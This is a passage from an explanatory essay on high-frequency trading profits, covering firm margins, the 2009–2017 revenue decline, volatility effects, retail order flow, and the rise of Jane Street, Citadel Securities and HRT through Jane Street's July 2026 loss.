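| KCG, 2013 to 2015 | $904 to $1,274 | 12% to 14% | 41% to 49% |
| Flow Traders, 2012 to 2015 | €125 to €400 | not separate | 53% to 65% |

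Jump's only public year, 2010, shows a total profit margin of 52% on revenue of $512 million.

The margins in the table overstate what the owners kept, because the listed costs include exchange fees, data, equipment and interest but not staff pay. In the sniping model, the cost of speed includes engineers. The filings also come from firms that were large and successful enough to publish them. A total for the industry would have to include the losses of firms that entered the race and lost. Across all firms, spending on speed could use up much of what speed earned, even while the leaders remained very profitable.

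Even so, a 50% margin leaves a lot of room for pay. The filings are good evidence that competition did not eliminate the leading firms' gains, at least in these years.

Equipment and connections were a smaller expense than talk of an arms race might suggest. Baron and colleagues put fixed costs, which do not rise with each trade, at 15% to 30% of total costs. But their 2014 examples are shares of trading revenue: 17.7% for Virtu, 22.7% for KCG and 27.2% for Flow Traders. As a share of listed costs, the figures are about 30% for Virtu and about 43% for KCG. Virtu's largest expense was the fees it paid on each trade, which took about a third of its revenue.

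Baron and colleagues see no clear trend in fixed costs within each firm, but GETCO's figures seem to show one. Its spending on communications and data rose from 4.5% of revenue (about $43 million) in 2009 to 17.2% (about $91 million) in 2012. Over the same period, its revenue fell and its margin shrank from 60% to 38%, as would be expected in an arms race. The other firms' figures start later, when their costs may already have risen.

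### Why rivals did not catch up

Anyone could rent space in a data centre and buy the same network cards as the leading firms, and the futures market had no official market makers with special rights. Money alone was apparently not enough to catch up with the leaders. Baron and colleagues suggest that skill was scarce and hard to move between firms. Firms kept their code and strategies secret, and many employees signed agreements not to take what they knew to a competitor, so a newcomer had to work out for itself how to use the equipment.

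Skill at managing positions also mattered. In Sweden, each standard deviation increase in how large a firm let its positions grow during the day went with earnings about 21,000 kronor a day lower, nearly as much as the premium for being the fastest firm. Firms that could unwind their positions quickly had an advantage, and that ability probably came partly from better models of when the next buyer or seller would arrive.

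A firm with an early lead could also use its earnings to stay ahead. In the 2012 draft, Baron and colleagues propose that a small advantage in experience or ability might let a firm keep investing in better technology than its rivals. The persistence of revenue fits this idea, but it would also fit a constant difference in talent.

Scale probably helped, because a firm that had built a fast system for one exchange could adapt it for others. The fastest firm's $1.6 million a year from Swedish shares would hardly have covered a team of engineers and a large cage in a data centre. If the firm used the same engineering in dozens of markets, it would have cost little in each. But bigger firms did not always spend a smaller share of their revenue on fixed costs. According to the filings, KCG had nearly twice Virtu's trading revenue in 2014 and spent a larger share of it on those costs.

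Only about half of the firms in the Swedish sample reacted at speeds close to the fastest, yet the others stayed in the market for years. In some models, a slower firm can make up for its lack of speed by offering more shares at each price or holding positions for longer. Firms outside the top five earned an estimated 10,900 kronor a day, which suggests that trading more slowly was a viable business, though a much smaller one.

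### One losing day in 1,238

When Virtu prepared to sell shares to the public in 2014, its prospectus reported only one losing day in 1,238 days of trading. The firm could have had that record even if only 51 or 52% of its trades were profitable, which is the figure its chief executive gave.

Suppose each trade wins or loses a dollar and 51% of trades win. The average gain is two cents per trade. Over *n* independent trades, the expected gain is 0.02*n* dollars, while the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is about √*n* dollars. The expected gain therefore grows faster than the uncertainty around it.

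| Trades a day | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a losing day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | $10 | about 40% |
| 1,000 | $20 | $32 | about 25% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | about 2% |
| 25,000 | $500 | $158 | about 1 in 1,300 |

A firm with a tiny edge can match Virtu's record if it makes 25,000 independent trades a day. Real trades are not fully independent, because a sudden fall in the market can hurt many positions at once. Firms limit this risk by holding small positions briefly.

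Trading in many markets also helps by making a firm's returns steadier. Analysts often measure this steadiness with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a firm's average return by the standard deviation of its returns and scales the result to a year. The top tenth of firms in Sweden had ratios above 11, compared with a long-run ratio of 0.31 for the S&P 500 share index. If daily results follow a bell curve, even a firm with a ratio of 11 loses money on about one day in four. A firm that had this ratio in each of twenty markets, with unrelated results, would lose money on only about one day in 1,200.

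The total is still small. In the example, 25,000 trades earn $500, and doubling that would require either twice as many opportunities or twice as much to trade at each one. As in the London races, extra speed creates neither. All the high-frequency accounts in the S&P 500 future together earned an average of about $1 million a day over the two years that Baron and colleagues studied, in a market where about $200 billion changed hands on a typical day in August 2010.

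The limit also restricted how much of their profits firms could usefully reinvest. Virtu's trading revenue in 2015 was 136% of its owners' equity. A firm that could keep reinvesting at anything like that rate would grow very quickly, but Virtu's revenue rose by about 14% a year between 2011 and 2015. Virtu may have had other reasons to pay money out, but extra capital would not have given it more stale quotes to take.

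*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* considers the extreme case of a trader who knows future prices and so never has to make a losing trade. Perfect foresight can make this trader's Sharpe ratio arbitrarily high, but the trader's profits are still limited.

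## Why revenue fell between 2009 and 2017

High-frequency traders' total revenue from US stocks fell sharply while the leading firms were reporting high profit margins. TABB Group, a consultancy, estimated that revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016. Business Insider's *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble* reported both figures, along with TABB's forecast of $0.9 billion for 2017. Rosenblatt Securities, a brokerage, estimated profit instead of revenue and found a similar fall.

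| Year | TABB, revenue ($ billion) | Rosenblatt, profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| 2014 | 1.3 | |
| 2016 | 1.1 | |
| 2017 (forecast) | 0.9 | |

TABB's 2012 estimate comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *High-Frequency Trading Profits Crushed … but Danger Remains Unchecked* (2013). TABB expected a small recovery to $2 billion in 2013, according to ThinkAdvisor's *High-Frequency Trading to Generate $2B This Year* (2013). The 2014 figure is from Deutsche Bank Research's *High-Frequency Trading* (2016), which appears to use the same series. Rosenblatt's October 2012 estimate for that year was at most $1.25 billion, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Profits from HFT Down 35% from Last Year*. NWAOnline (2014) gives a later one of as little as $810 million.

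According to TABB's figures, almost nine-tenths of the fall in revenue between 2009 and 2016 had happened by 2012. The unusually calm markets of 2017, which many traders blamed at the time, can explain only the last part of the decline through 2017.

### Estimating a secretive industry

Most trading firms publish no accounts, so TABB had to estimate their profits indirectly. *What Percentage of U.S. Equity Trades Are High Frequency Trades?* (2010) quotes TABB's research director, Adam Sussman, on sizing "an industry that will never reveal its true number". TABB surveyed 115 head traders at investment institutions, scaled up their trading volumes and used official data to estimate trading by individuals. After adding exchange data, it concluded that high-frequency firms accounted for 61% of shares traded, counting the buyer and the seller in each trade separately. It then multiplied the number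 of shares these firms traded by a profit of $0.0024 per share, a figure it had discussed with trading firms, to get $8 billion a year.

The answer depends heavily on that $0.0024. Rosenblatt put the 2009 figure at about $0.001, which would cut the $8 billion to $3.3 billion. The brokerage Themis Trading (2012) cites another TABB estimate of $21 billion for 2009.

Both series also leave out futures, options, bonds, currencies and every other country. Virtu and KCG alone took in more from trading in 2014 than TABB's figure of $1.3 billion for the whole industry.

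TABB's figures are also hard to reconcile with the London race study. The study's worldwide estimate implies that races in US shares were worth nearly $3 billion in 2018, about three times TABB's forecast for all high-frequency revenue from those shares in 2017. A gap this large suggests that at least one estimate is well off, although some difference is possible because 2018 was more volatile, banks and hedge funds win some races, and a firm's net revenue is reduced by its losses when its own quotes are sniped. The fall in revenue is more certain than its size, since TABB, Rosenblatt and GETCO's accounts all show it.

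### Calmer markets and fewer shares

Prices swung widely during the financial crisis and much less afterwards. The VIX, which measures the S&P 500 volatility implied by option prices, averaged 32.69 in 2008 and 14.86 in early 2014, according to NWAOnline. The average gap between the S&P 500's daily high and low shrank from 2.7% to 0.9%. Markets Media's *The End of an Era?* (2017) reports that the VIX's average close in July 2017 was 10.3, then a record low.

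Lower volume means fewer chances to trade, and lower volatility means less to earn from each one. Rosenblatt's figures, which Advanced Trading quotes from *Bloomberg Businessweek*, allow a rough split between the two. High-frequency firms traded about 3.25 billion shares a day in 2009 and 1.6 billion in 2012. Their average profit fell from about a tenth of a cent per share to a twentieth. Each figure halved, which together implies a fall of 75%, and Rosenblatt's total did fall by about that much, from $4.9 billion to $1.25 billion. (The levels do not fit, since 3.25 billion shares a day at a tenth of a cent comes to only $0.8 billion a year.)

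Over the same three years, the firms' share of all trading fell from 66% to about half. That implies the market's total volume fell by about 35%, which alone would have reduced profits by the same proportion. Lower volume does not explain the firms' smaller share or thinner margins, although calm markets probably account for some of the fall in margins.

TABB Group thought that share volumes were "in a bit of a bubble from 2008 to 2010", so 2009 is an unusually high starting point. But revenue did not recover when volume did. US share trading averaged 6.9 billion shares a day in 2015, the most since 2011, according to TABB Group's *New TABB Equity Digest* (2016), yet TABB's revenue estimate for 2016 was still lower than its estimate for 2014.

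### The return of volatility in 2018 and 2020

If revenue had fallen only because rivals got faster, a return of volatility should have done little to raise it. Virtu's accounts are the best public series for checking this, though its purchases of KCG in the third quarter of 2017 and ITG, a broker, in March 2019 make its revenue harder to compare across years.

The cleanest comparison is between the last quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2018. Virtu already owned KCG, and its rivals are unlikely to have changed much in three months. Virtu reported that realised volatility, a measure of how much share prices actually moved, rose from 5.7 to 19.8 (Virtu Financial, 2018), while its trading income rose by 42%, from $286 million to $406 million.

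Virtu's income then fell to $259 million in the second quarter of 2018 and $236 million in the third, according to Virtu Financial. It recovered to $366 million in the volatile fourth quarter, but was only $229 million in the muted fourth quarter of 2019 (Virtu Financial, 2020). Income was therefore clearly but loosely linked to volatility. A rise of about 250% in volatility increased Virtu's income by only 42%, although Richard Repetto, an analyst at Sandler O'Neill, told Markets Media that high-frequency results were "exponentially tied to volatility".

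The Covid-19 pandemic provided a stronger test. The next table covers only Virtu Financial's market making, to exclude most of the effect of its purchase of ITG. The figures come from its annual report (Virtu Financial, 2020) and show income after exchange fees and other direct trading costs.

| Virtu's income from market making ($ million) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 745 | 476 | 1,549 |
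| Bonds, currencies, commodities, options and other | 183 | 129 | 234 |
| Average per trading day, all markets | 3.7 | 2.4 | 7.0 |

The S&P 500's realised volatility was 145% higher in 2020 than in 2019, and US share volume was 55% higher. Virtu Financial's income from shares more than tripled, so it must have earned far more on each share it traded. Virtu explains that spreads widen in volatile markets because people will pay more to trade immediately. Some of the extra income probably came from filling orders for retail brokers, which does not depend mainly on winning races.

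So competition was not the whole cause of the earlier decline, but it was probably part of it. In 2017 Larry Tabb, TABB's founder, told Business Insider that normal volatility might restore the industry's revenue to $1 billion or $1.5 billion, "but not $2 billion or $3 billion". If the industry's revenue from US stocks had tripled in 2020 as Virtu's did, it would have risen from about $1 billion to about $3 billion. That is less than half of TABB's figure for 2009, when markets were about as turbulent. This is a crude calculation from one firm, but it suggests that something besides calm markets had reduced what these firms could earn.

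### What catching up could explain

Deutsche Bank Research judged that competition mattered more than volatility in the fall in revenue, noting that price moves of five standard deviations were 2.5 times as common in US stocks between 2010 and 2015 as between 2001 and 2006. This is weak evidence about a decline that began in 2009, because neither period includes the financial crisis. The measure also counts moves that are large relative to normal ones, so a calm market can have many of them.

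Traders said much the same about competition. Doug Duquette, of the software company Vertex Analytics, told Meyer and colleagues that many participants had "achieved speed parity". In the sniping model, speed parity among snipers changes who wins each race and how much they spend to win, but not their combined revenue, so it does not explain why that revenue fell.

Revenue would fall if banks, brokers and funds also got faster equipment, because they would leave fewer stale quotes for fast traders to take. In London, slower traders had posted most of the offers taken in races and seldom tried to cancel them. By 2017 brokers had narrowed the speed gap, according to Markets Media. Renaissance Technologies, a large quantitative hedge fund, had applied for a patent on a precision clock that would make its orders execute on several exchanges at once, so nobody could see a trade on one exchange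 and beat Renaissance to the next.

Investors also moved some of their trading away from high-frequency firms. Deutsche Bank Research cites estimates that 16% of US share trades took place off the exchanges in 2008 and about 40% in 2014. Some of this trading went to "dark pools", which hide orders until they trade. High-frequency firms were active in pools that matched small orders but less active in those built for large blocks of shares.

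### Faster arbitrage for less money

The best evidence that competition can shrink the profit on each trade comes from cryptocurrency. *A Truckload of Satoshis* covers trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, from 2017 to May 2023. It looks for traders who got a better rate between two coins by going through a third. For instance, a trader might sell bitcoin for dogecoin and then dogecoin for ether, and end up with more ether than by trading directly.

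The exchange's public records do not identify traders, so the researchers matched trades by size and timing and found 402 million pairs likely made by the same trader. Where the first trade had begun as a standing offer, the most common delay between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. This delay does not measure how fast traders react to news, but a trader who is slow to make the second trade risks missing its price.

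The price gaps also narrowed, averaging 6 basis points over the whole period but 3.8 in the spring of 2023. Two trades against standing offers cost 4.8 basis points at Binance's lowest published fees, more than the average gap that spring. The researchers suspect that some traders had negotiated lower fees. They estimate total profits of $31.2 million after published fees, or a few cents per pair of trades.

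The delays also shortened on Kraken, a smaller exchange, but returns showed no clear trend. The method picks out pairs that look profitable and misses failed attempts, so it cannot measure what arbitrage earned after losses.

Between Chicago and New York, each opportunity kept its value as races became faster. Cryptocurrency may differ because of how its price gaps arise. When a future jumps by a set amount, the whole gap appears at once, and even the fastest trader cannot make it smaller. A gap between cryptocurrency prices may build up over several trades, and traders competing to act first would then close it while it was still small.

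### Higher fees reduced profit more than revenue

Exchanges raised their charges throughout these years. Revenue from data, access and technology at the three largest US exchange groups grew by 62% between the start of 2010 and late 2015, according to TABB Group's *Market Data Deathmatch Is Impacting Investors Despite Efficiency Of U.S. Equity Market* (2016). But trading revenue is what a firm earns before paying these fees, so higher fees could reduce it only indirectly, by driving firms out or making some trades not worth attempting.

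The accounts of GETCO separate the two effects.

| GETCO ($ million) | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading gains | 865 | 893 | 526 |
| Regulatory, exchange and execution fees | 304 | 289 | 186 |
| Staff | 222 | 245 | 161 |
| Colocation and data lines | 55 | 81 | 84 |
| Net income | 162 | 163 | 16 |

GETCO's trading gains fell by $367 million, or 41%, in 2012, while the cost of colocation and data lines rose by less than $3 million. Fixed costs did not start the decline, but they made net income fall much further, by 90%. GETCO paid less in trading fees because it traded less, and it spent less on staff, but it still had to pay for its place in the data centres.

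### How much investors gained

A market maker's revenue is roughly the number of shares it trades multiplied by the part of the spread it keeps. In *Written Testimony to the United States Senate*, Tabb (2012) gives an example in which market makers can earn up to $100,000 from a stock that trades 10 million shares with a one-cent spread, but only $1,000 from one that trades 1,000 shares with a one-dollar spread. Electronic firms therefore moved into the busiest stocks first and undercut the older market makers in the stocks that had earned them the most.

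*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) is the best-known evidence that investors gained from automated trading. Between January and May 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its best prices automatically, one group of stocks at a time. The faster updates helped computers more than people, so the researchers could compare stocks that already had them with those that did not yet. They measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded.

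In one study, more algorithmic trading narrowed the spread in large companies' shares, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. The effect on small companies' shares was unclear. Market makers earned more per trade for a time, so they did not pass on all the gain at once. The study is good evidence that automation can make trading cheaper, but the change it examined came six years before revenue peaked.

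Jones (2013) notes in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?* that liquidity improved steadily as high-frequency trading grew, but warns that one did not necessarily cause the other. The fall in revenue after 2009 is similarly hard to attribute to competition, because spreads narrow in calm markets even if competition stays the same. In the running example, halving the number of price jumps makes quoting less dangerous. With competition unchanged, this cuts the half-spread investors pay from 1 cent to about 0.53 cents and the firms' revenue by almost half.

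Revenue can rise while spreads narrow if people trade much more. Financier Worldwide's *Equity market microstructure and the challenges of regulating HFT* (2015) cites estimates that high-frequency firms' total profits were up to ten times those of traditional market makers, although spreads had fallen. After 2009, volume no longer grew fast enough to make up for thinner margins.

Some of the lost revenue almost certainly went to investors, but no source shows how much. Rosenblatt estimated that firms' margin fell from a tenth of a cent a share to a twentieth. If competition forced firms to pass on that whole fall, somebody who traded 10,000 shares with them would have saved $5.

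### GETCO, Knight and Virtu

Calm markets affect every firm, so they cannot explain why one loses market share to others. GETCO handled as much as 19% of US share trading in 2009 but about 3% in the second quarter of 2013, according to a company filing that Themis Trading quotes. Its market-making business lost $1.9 million that quarter. GETCO may have chosen to give up trades that were no longer profitable for it, but that would still mean other firms could profit from them. Virtu's trading revenue, by contrast, rose between 2011 and 2015.

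GETCO held $428 million in cash at the end of 2012, far more than the cost of a new microwave network, but its capital did not preserve its lead in trading. In 2010 and 2011 it had used $52 million of that capital to buy rights to act as a designated market maker on the New York Stock Exchange, a role descended from that of the old floor specialist. Its investments also produced a paper gain of $114 million in 2012, seven times its net income.

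Much of that gain probably came from Knight Capital, a larger and older market maker that filled orders for retail brokers. GETCO helped rescue Knight after a trading error in August 2012 cost Knight more than $400 million. That December, GETCO outbid Virtu for the whole company, Finextra reports. The merger of GETCO and Knight Capital Group (2013) created KCG the following summer. Virtu bought KCG four years later for $1.4 billion.

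GETCO lost its lead in US share trading, and its independence, within about four years of its 2009 peak. The Philadelphia broker of the 1840s kept his lead for about five years. GETCO's owners did better than the broker because they ended up with part of a much larger firm, but they used cash and investments to get that stake after GETCO had lost its trading lead. Knight's fall is weaker evidence about speed, because a software failure caused it.

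Other firms also sold their trading businesses. DRW bought Chopper Trading and RGM Advisors, and Teza Technologies sold its high-frequency business to Virtu and Quantlab. Spencer Mindlin, an analyst at Aite Group, told Markets Media that the winners were now the firms best able to spread the cost of their technology across many markets.

### Fewer races, same winners

The industry's income from races depends on how many there are as well as on what each is worth, so revenue could fall even though races kept their value and a few firms kept winning them.

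Suppose a market has 1,000 races a day, each worth £2. A leading firm wins 20% of them and a small firm wins 4%, and each pays £50 a day to stay fast. Then the market calms, and the number of races falls to 400 a day.

| | 1,000 races a day | 400 races a day |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each race | £2 | £2 |
| All firms' revenue | £2,000 | £800 |
| Leading firm, after the cost of speed | £350 | £110 |
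| Small firm, after the cost of speed | £30 | −£18 |

Total revenue falls by 60%, although each race is still worth the same and each firm still wins the same share. The small firm then loses money and leaves, and the others split its races, so the market becomes more concentrated as it shrinks. Sam Mehta, a former executive at Sun Trading, described this to Meyer and colleagues in 2018. He said the largest firms would be fine because of their volume and number of strategies, but those in the middle "just can't survive".

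## How trading firms grew after 2019

In 2017 TABB expected all high-frequency firms together to earn $0.9 billion from US stocks. In 2025 Jane Street, a New York firm with 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion from trading. It overtook JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, whose trading revenue was $35.8 billion according to Reuters (Sen, 2026). Two other electronic trading firms, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading (HRT), took in about $12 billion each.

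These totals do not mean that the old business recovered. Jane Street trades funds, bonds, options, commodities and currencies around the world as well as US shares. Its total also includes gains on long-term investments (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*).

Trading firms outside the banks earned $114 billion in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to an estimate by the research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich, reported in Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Banks still earned more than twice as much, $260.7 billion, but that was only 13% more than the year before. After the financial crisis, regulators limited the risks banks could take, and trading firms took over some of their business. Crisil could not say whether the new level would last or was the peak of an unusually good market.

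### Four firms' revenue

Virtu is the only public company in the next table. Most of the other firms' figures come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the early years have gaps.

| Net trading revenue ($ billion) | Jane Street | Citadel Securities | HRT | Virtu (market making) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | | 0.6 |
| 2020 | | | | 1.8 |
| 2022 | | 7.5 | | |
| 2023 | 10.6 | 6.3 | | |
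| 2024 | 14.2 (nine months) | 9.7 | about 8 | |
| 2025 | 39.6 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 0.45 (second quarter) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16.1 | about 4.5 | 6.4 | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | | 7.3 | 11.4 | 0.58 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | | 3.4 | over 3 | |
| 2026 so far | over 40 (to mid-August) | over 15 (nine months) | over 21 (nine months) | |

Citadel Securities grew earliest, as far as these records show. Seligson and Doherty report 15 consecutive quarters of revenue above $1 billion in *Citadel Securities Revenue Jumps to $1.8 Billion on Volatility*. The run appears to end with the third quarter of 2023, so it would have begun in early 2020, when the pandemic reached the markets. Revenue dipped in 2023, then rose 55% in 2024, enough to pass Barclays and Deutsche Bank, according to Hedgeweek. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) gives the total for 2025,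 and *Sing Tao Daily* (2026) gives the total for the first nine months of 2026.

Jane Street's growth came later and was much steeper. It earned $10.6 billion in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg (2024), and $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

Virtu, whose accounts served as a guide to the earlier period, grew far less. Its market making brought in $580 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (2026). That is nearly as much as it brought in during all of 2019, but a twentieth of what HRT took in during that quarter. Virtu's headline revenue is larger because it includes money it passes on to exchanges and brokers. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, AP's *Virtu Financial* (2025) reported revenue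 of $824.8 million and adjusted revenue of $467 million.

Turbulent markets helped all four firms, as they had in 2018 and 2020. Citadel Securities and HRT both earned less than half as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, so neither firm's best quarter is a good guide to its normal income.

### How much could have come from races

HRT's $11.4 billion in one quarter exceeded the estimated $7 billion that all races in shares worldwide were worth in all of 2020. Even if the value of those races had since doubled to $14 billion a year, they would have accounted for only about an eighth of the $114 billion that trading firms earned in 2025.

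That fraction is probably too low, since the estimate covers only shares. But to account for even half of the total, races would need to have been worth $57 billion, eight times the 2020 estimate for shares. Nothing in the studies of Chicago, London or Stockholm suggests that races were worth that much.

Crisil's breakdown of the money does not separate fast trading from slower trading. Crisil attributes $84.3 billion to proprietary trading and investment, where a firm uses its own capital, and $30.2 billion to market making. A sniper's winnings would presumably count as proprietary trading, along with gains on shares that a firm has owned for a year. Market making includes both quotes that a firm must cancel within microseconds and offers for bonds that trade once a week.

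### Retail orders

When somebody buys shares through an app, the order often never reaches an exchange. The broker sends it to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills the order from its own account and often pays the broker for sending it. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of US retail stock trades, according to *Sing Tao Daily*.

Wholesalers want these orders because the people who place them seldom know anything that will move the price in the next few minutes. In the earlier break-even example, if one trade in fifty were informed rather than one in ten, a market maker would need a half-spread of 0.2 cents, down from one cent.

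The wholesaler can then offer the customer a better price than the exchange does and still make money. Suppose the exchange's half-spread is 1 cent a share and the wholesaler charges 0.7 cents. If it loses an average of 0.2 cents to informed customers, it has 0.5 cents left. Brokers received an average of 13.4 cents per 100 shares, or about 0.13 cents a share, in the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged*. After paying that, the wholesaler in this example would keep about 0.37 cents a share.

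The broker chooses where to send such an order, so nobody can win it by reaching it first. The wholesaler still needs fast price data and connections, because otherwise it would fill orders at stale prices or hedge them too late. But getting a microsecond faster would bring in few extra orders.

Citadel Securities paid $123.1 million for orders in shares that quarter and Virtu paid $88.7 million. Global Trading lists Jane Street and HRT among the smaller buyers. At the average rate, Citadel Securities' payments would have bought orders for about 92 billion shares. To earn half of its revenue for the quarter from those orders, it would have had to keep about 1.4 cents a share. That is nearly three times the half-spread on a stock with a one-cent spread, so it probably earned most of its money elsewhere. (The revenue figure, $2.64 billion, is from *Jane Street and Citadel Q3 revenues at record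 levels* (2025).)

Some of the rest came from options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Options usually have wider spreads, as a percentage of their price, than the shares they are based on, so a retail order in options can be worth more to a wholesaler. Citadel Securities is also hiring people to win business from large institutions, which puts it in competition with banks. No published figures break down its revenue by these activities.

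### Funds, options and private stakes

Jane Street made its name in exchange-traded funds such as SPY. A market maker in these funds compares the price of a fund's shares with the value of the assets the fund holds. Suppose shares in a bond fund trade at $100.20, while the bonds behind each share are worth $100.00. A trading firm can sell the fund's shares, buy the bonds and hand them to the fund's manager in exchange for new shares. The firm makes 20 cents a share, less costs.

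This is ordinary arbitrage, but the hard part is working out that the bonds are worth $100.00. Some bonds go days without a trade, so the firm has to estimate their value from other prices, and it may have to hold them for a while. A firm whose estimate is reliably two cents closer than a rival's can quote a better price and win the business, even if the rival is faster.

SPY is different because the futures price in Chicago shows almost exactly what the fund is worth. The fastest traders earn the gap between the two prices, as they did in 2011. A figure for Jane Street's total income from funds would therefore not show how much of that income came from speed.

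Options trading also depends on both speed and forecasting. A single company's shares may have hundreds of options, and all of their prices should change when the share price does. A slow market maker leaves hundreds of stale quotes for snipers to trade against. Once it is fast enough to avoid this, its profit depends largely on how well it forecasts the share's volatility over the following days or months.

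According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025), India brought in $2.3 billion for Jane Street in 2024, more than a tenth of the firm's revenue. India's share fell to about 3% in the first half of 2025, before the Indian regulator temporarily barred the firm from trading. Jane Street's total revenue for that half-year was still about double that of a year earlier, which suggests that its income is spread widely.

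Some of Jane Street's revenue did not come from trading in the usual sense. The firm owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. Private investments added about $830 million, or 12%, to its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, most of it from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). The share for the record fourth quarter is not public. Sen also describes a part of the firm that works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months.

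### Forecasts, capital and computing

Hudson River Trading (HRT) is the most useful case for judging how the importance of speed changed, because it started as a high-frequency firm. It has since added strategies that hold positions for longer and invested more in AI-driven forecasts, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026). Samu (2025) describes the approach of its chief executive, Oaz Nir, as a "prediction game" rather than a contest of pure speed.

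Trading on longer forecasts can use much more capital than sniping can. A sniper can buy only what somebody still offers at the old price. If a firm's forecasts of the next day's prices earn an average of 0.05% a day on the money it invests, it makes $50,000 a day with $100 million and $5 million a day, or about $1.25 billion a year, with $10 billion. Its own orders will eventually move prices against it, but only after it has invested far more than the value of one stale quote.

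HRT had roughly $20 billion of trading capital at the end of March 2026, and its revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, was 128% of that capital. Virtu's trading revenue in 2015 was 136% of its owners' equity, which implies equity of about $560 million. Trading capital and owners' equity are not identical measures, and early 2026 was an exceptional time. If the two measures are roughly comparable, HRT brought in about as much revenue per dollar of capital as Virtu had, with about 36 times as much capital.

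Such profits let a firm supply much of its own capital. In the second quarter of 2026, Hudson River Trading made a profit of $7.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion, a margin of 65%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Citadel Securities made $3.3 billion in the same quarter, or 45% of its revenue, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Jane Street's margin was 68% in the second quarter of 2025, based on the figures in Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*.

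Jane Street has no outside shareholders to pay, so it can keep its profits and use them to hold larger positions for longer. The firms also borrow. HRT sought to borrow another $600 million in 2026, partly to increase its trading capacity. Jane Street arranged $14.6 billion of private debt that August, mostly to replace older loans.

Firms spend part of the money on computers that have little to do with reaction times. They use them for machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past orders and prices instead of following rules that a person wrote. This takes large clusters of processors, which can be far from any exchange. HRT's head of AI, Iain Dunning, said that the firm would have dramatically more computing capacity in 2027 than in 2026. Davies (2026) reports in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* that XTX Markets, another electronic trading firm,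 has opened its own data centre in Finland.

A larger model may forecast better, but it takes longer to run. A firm can have the model calculate in advance what each security is worth and use a fast chip to react to the market. Its profit then depends on both the model and the chip, and even the firm may find it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Where microseconds still decide

The table sorts the businesses by what mainly decides who earns the money. No firm publishes its revenue in these categories, so the sorting is based on how each business works.

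| Business | What mainly decides who earns the money | Value of another microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| Sniping and places in the queue | Whose message arrives first | Decisive |
| Quoting busy shares, futures and SPY | Cancelling in time, and good short forecasts | High |
| Quoting options | Updating many prices quickly, and forecasting volatility | High when share prices jump, otherwise modest |
| Retail orders | The broker's choice of wholesaler, and the price that the wholesaler can offer | Low, though slow firms cannot compete |
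| Bond funds and large trades for institutions | Estimates of value, and capital to hold positions | Low |
| Forecasts over hours or days | Quality of the forecast, and capital | Very low |
| Stakes in private companies | Choice of company, and patience | None |

Profits from forecasting prices a few seconds or minutes ahead are the hardest to classify. If a model predicts that a price will rise over the next ten seconds, a rival with a similar model will try to buy the same shares, and the faster firm will get more of them. In the S&P 500 future, the highest-earning accounts made money on price moves lasting minutes to hours, yet those that ranked higher for speed still earned more. HRT could have made much of its $11.4 billion this way, in which case the money was a reward for both forecasting and speed.

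### Jane Street's July 2026 loss

In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, more than it had earned in all of 2023. It was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. The public learned of the loss only because Jane Street was refinancing its debt and had to tell the new lenders.

Nearly half of the loss came from Jane Street's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024 to bet on companies that would gain from AI. PPC Land (2026) reports that the fund's holdings were about four times as large as its own capital. With that much borrowing, a 17% fall in the value of the holdings wipes out about 67% of the fund's capital, and a 25% fall wipes out all of it.

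AI stocks fell hard that month. Micron, a maker of memory chips, lost 29% and its rival SanDisk lost 47%, according to *Securities Times* (2026). At the end of July, the fund's banks demanded more collateral than it could provide, and it sold most of its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel. Ken Griffin, who runs Citadel, also founded Citadel Securities. The fund's portfolio lost 67% that month, as Sen and Saini reported for Reuters.

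According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone*, Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion in the fund, and the stake had grown to $10 billion before it lost up to $7 billion. This fits the fund's own figure, since 67% of $10 billion is $6.7 billion, and Jane Street's statement that the investment was still profitable over its whole life.

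The other $8 billion or so came from positions that Jane Street held itself. The *Journal* linked this part to the firm's decision to cut its remaining AI-related holdings. According to an internal memo that Wallstreetcn quotes from Reuters, Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares outside AI, and the losses were largely in the same trades that had done very well in the second quarter.

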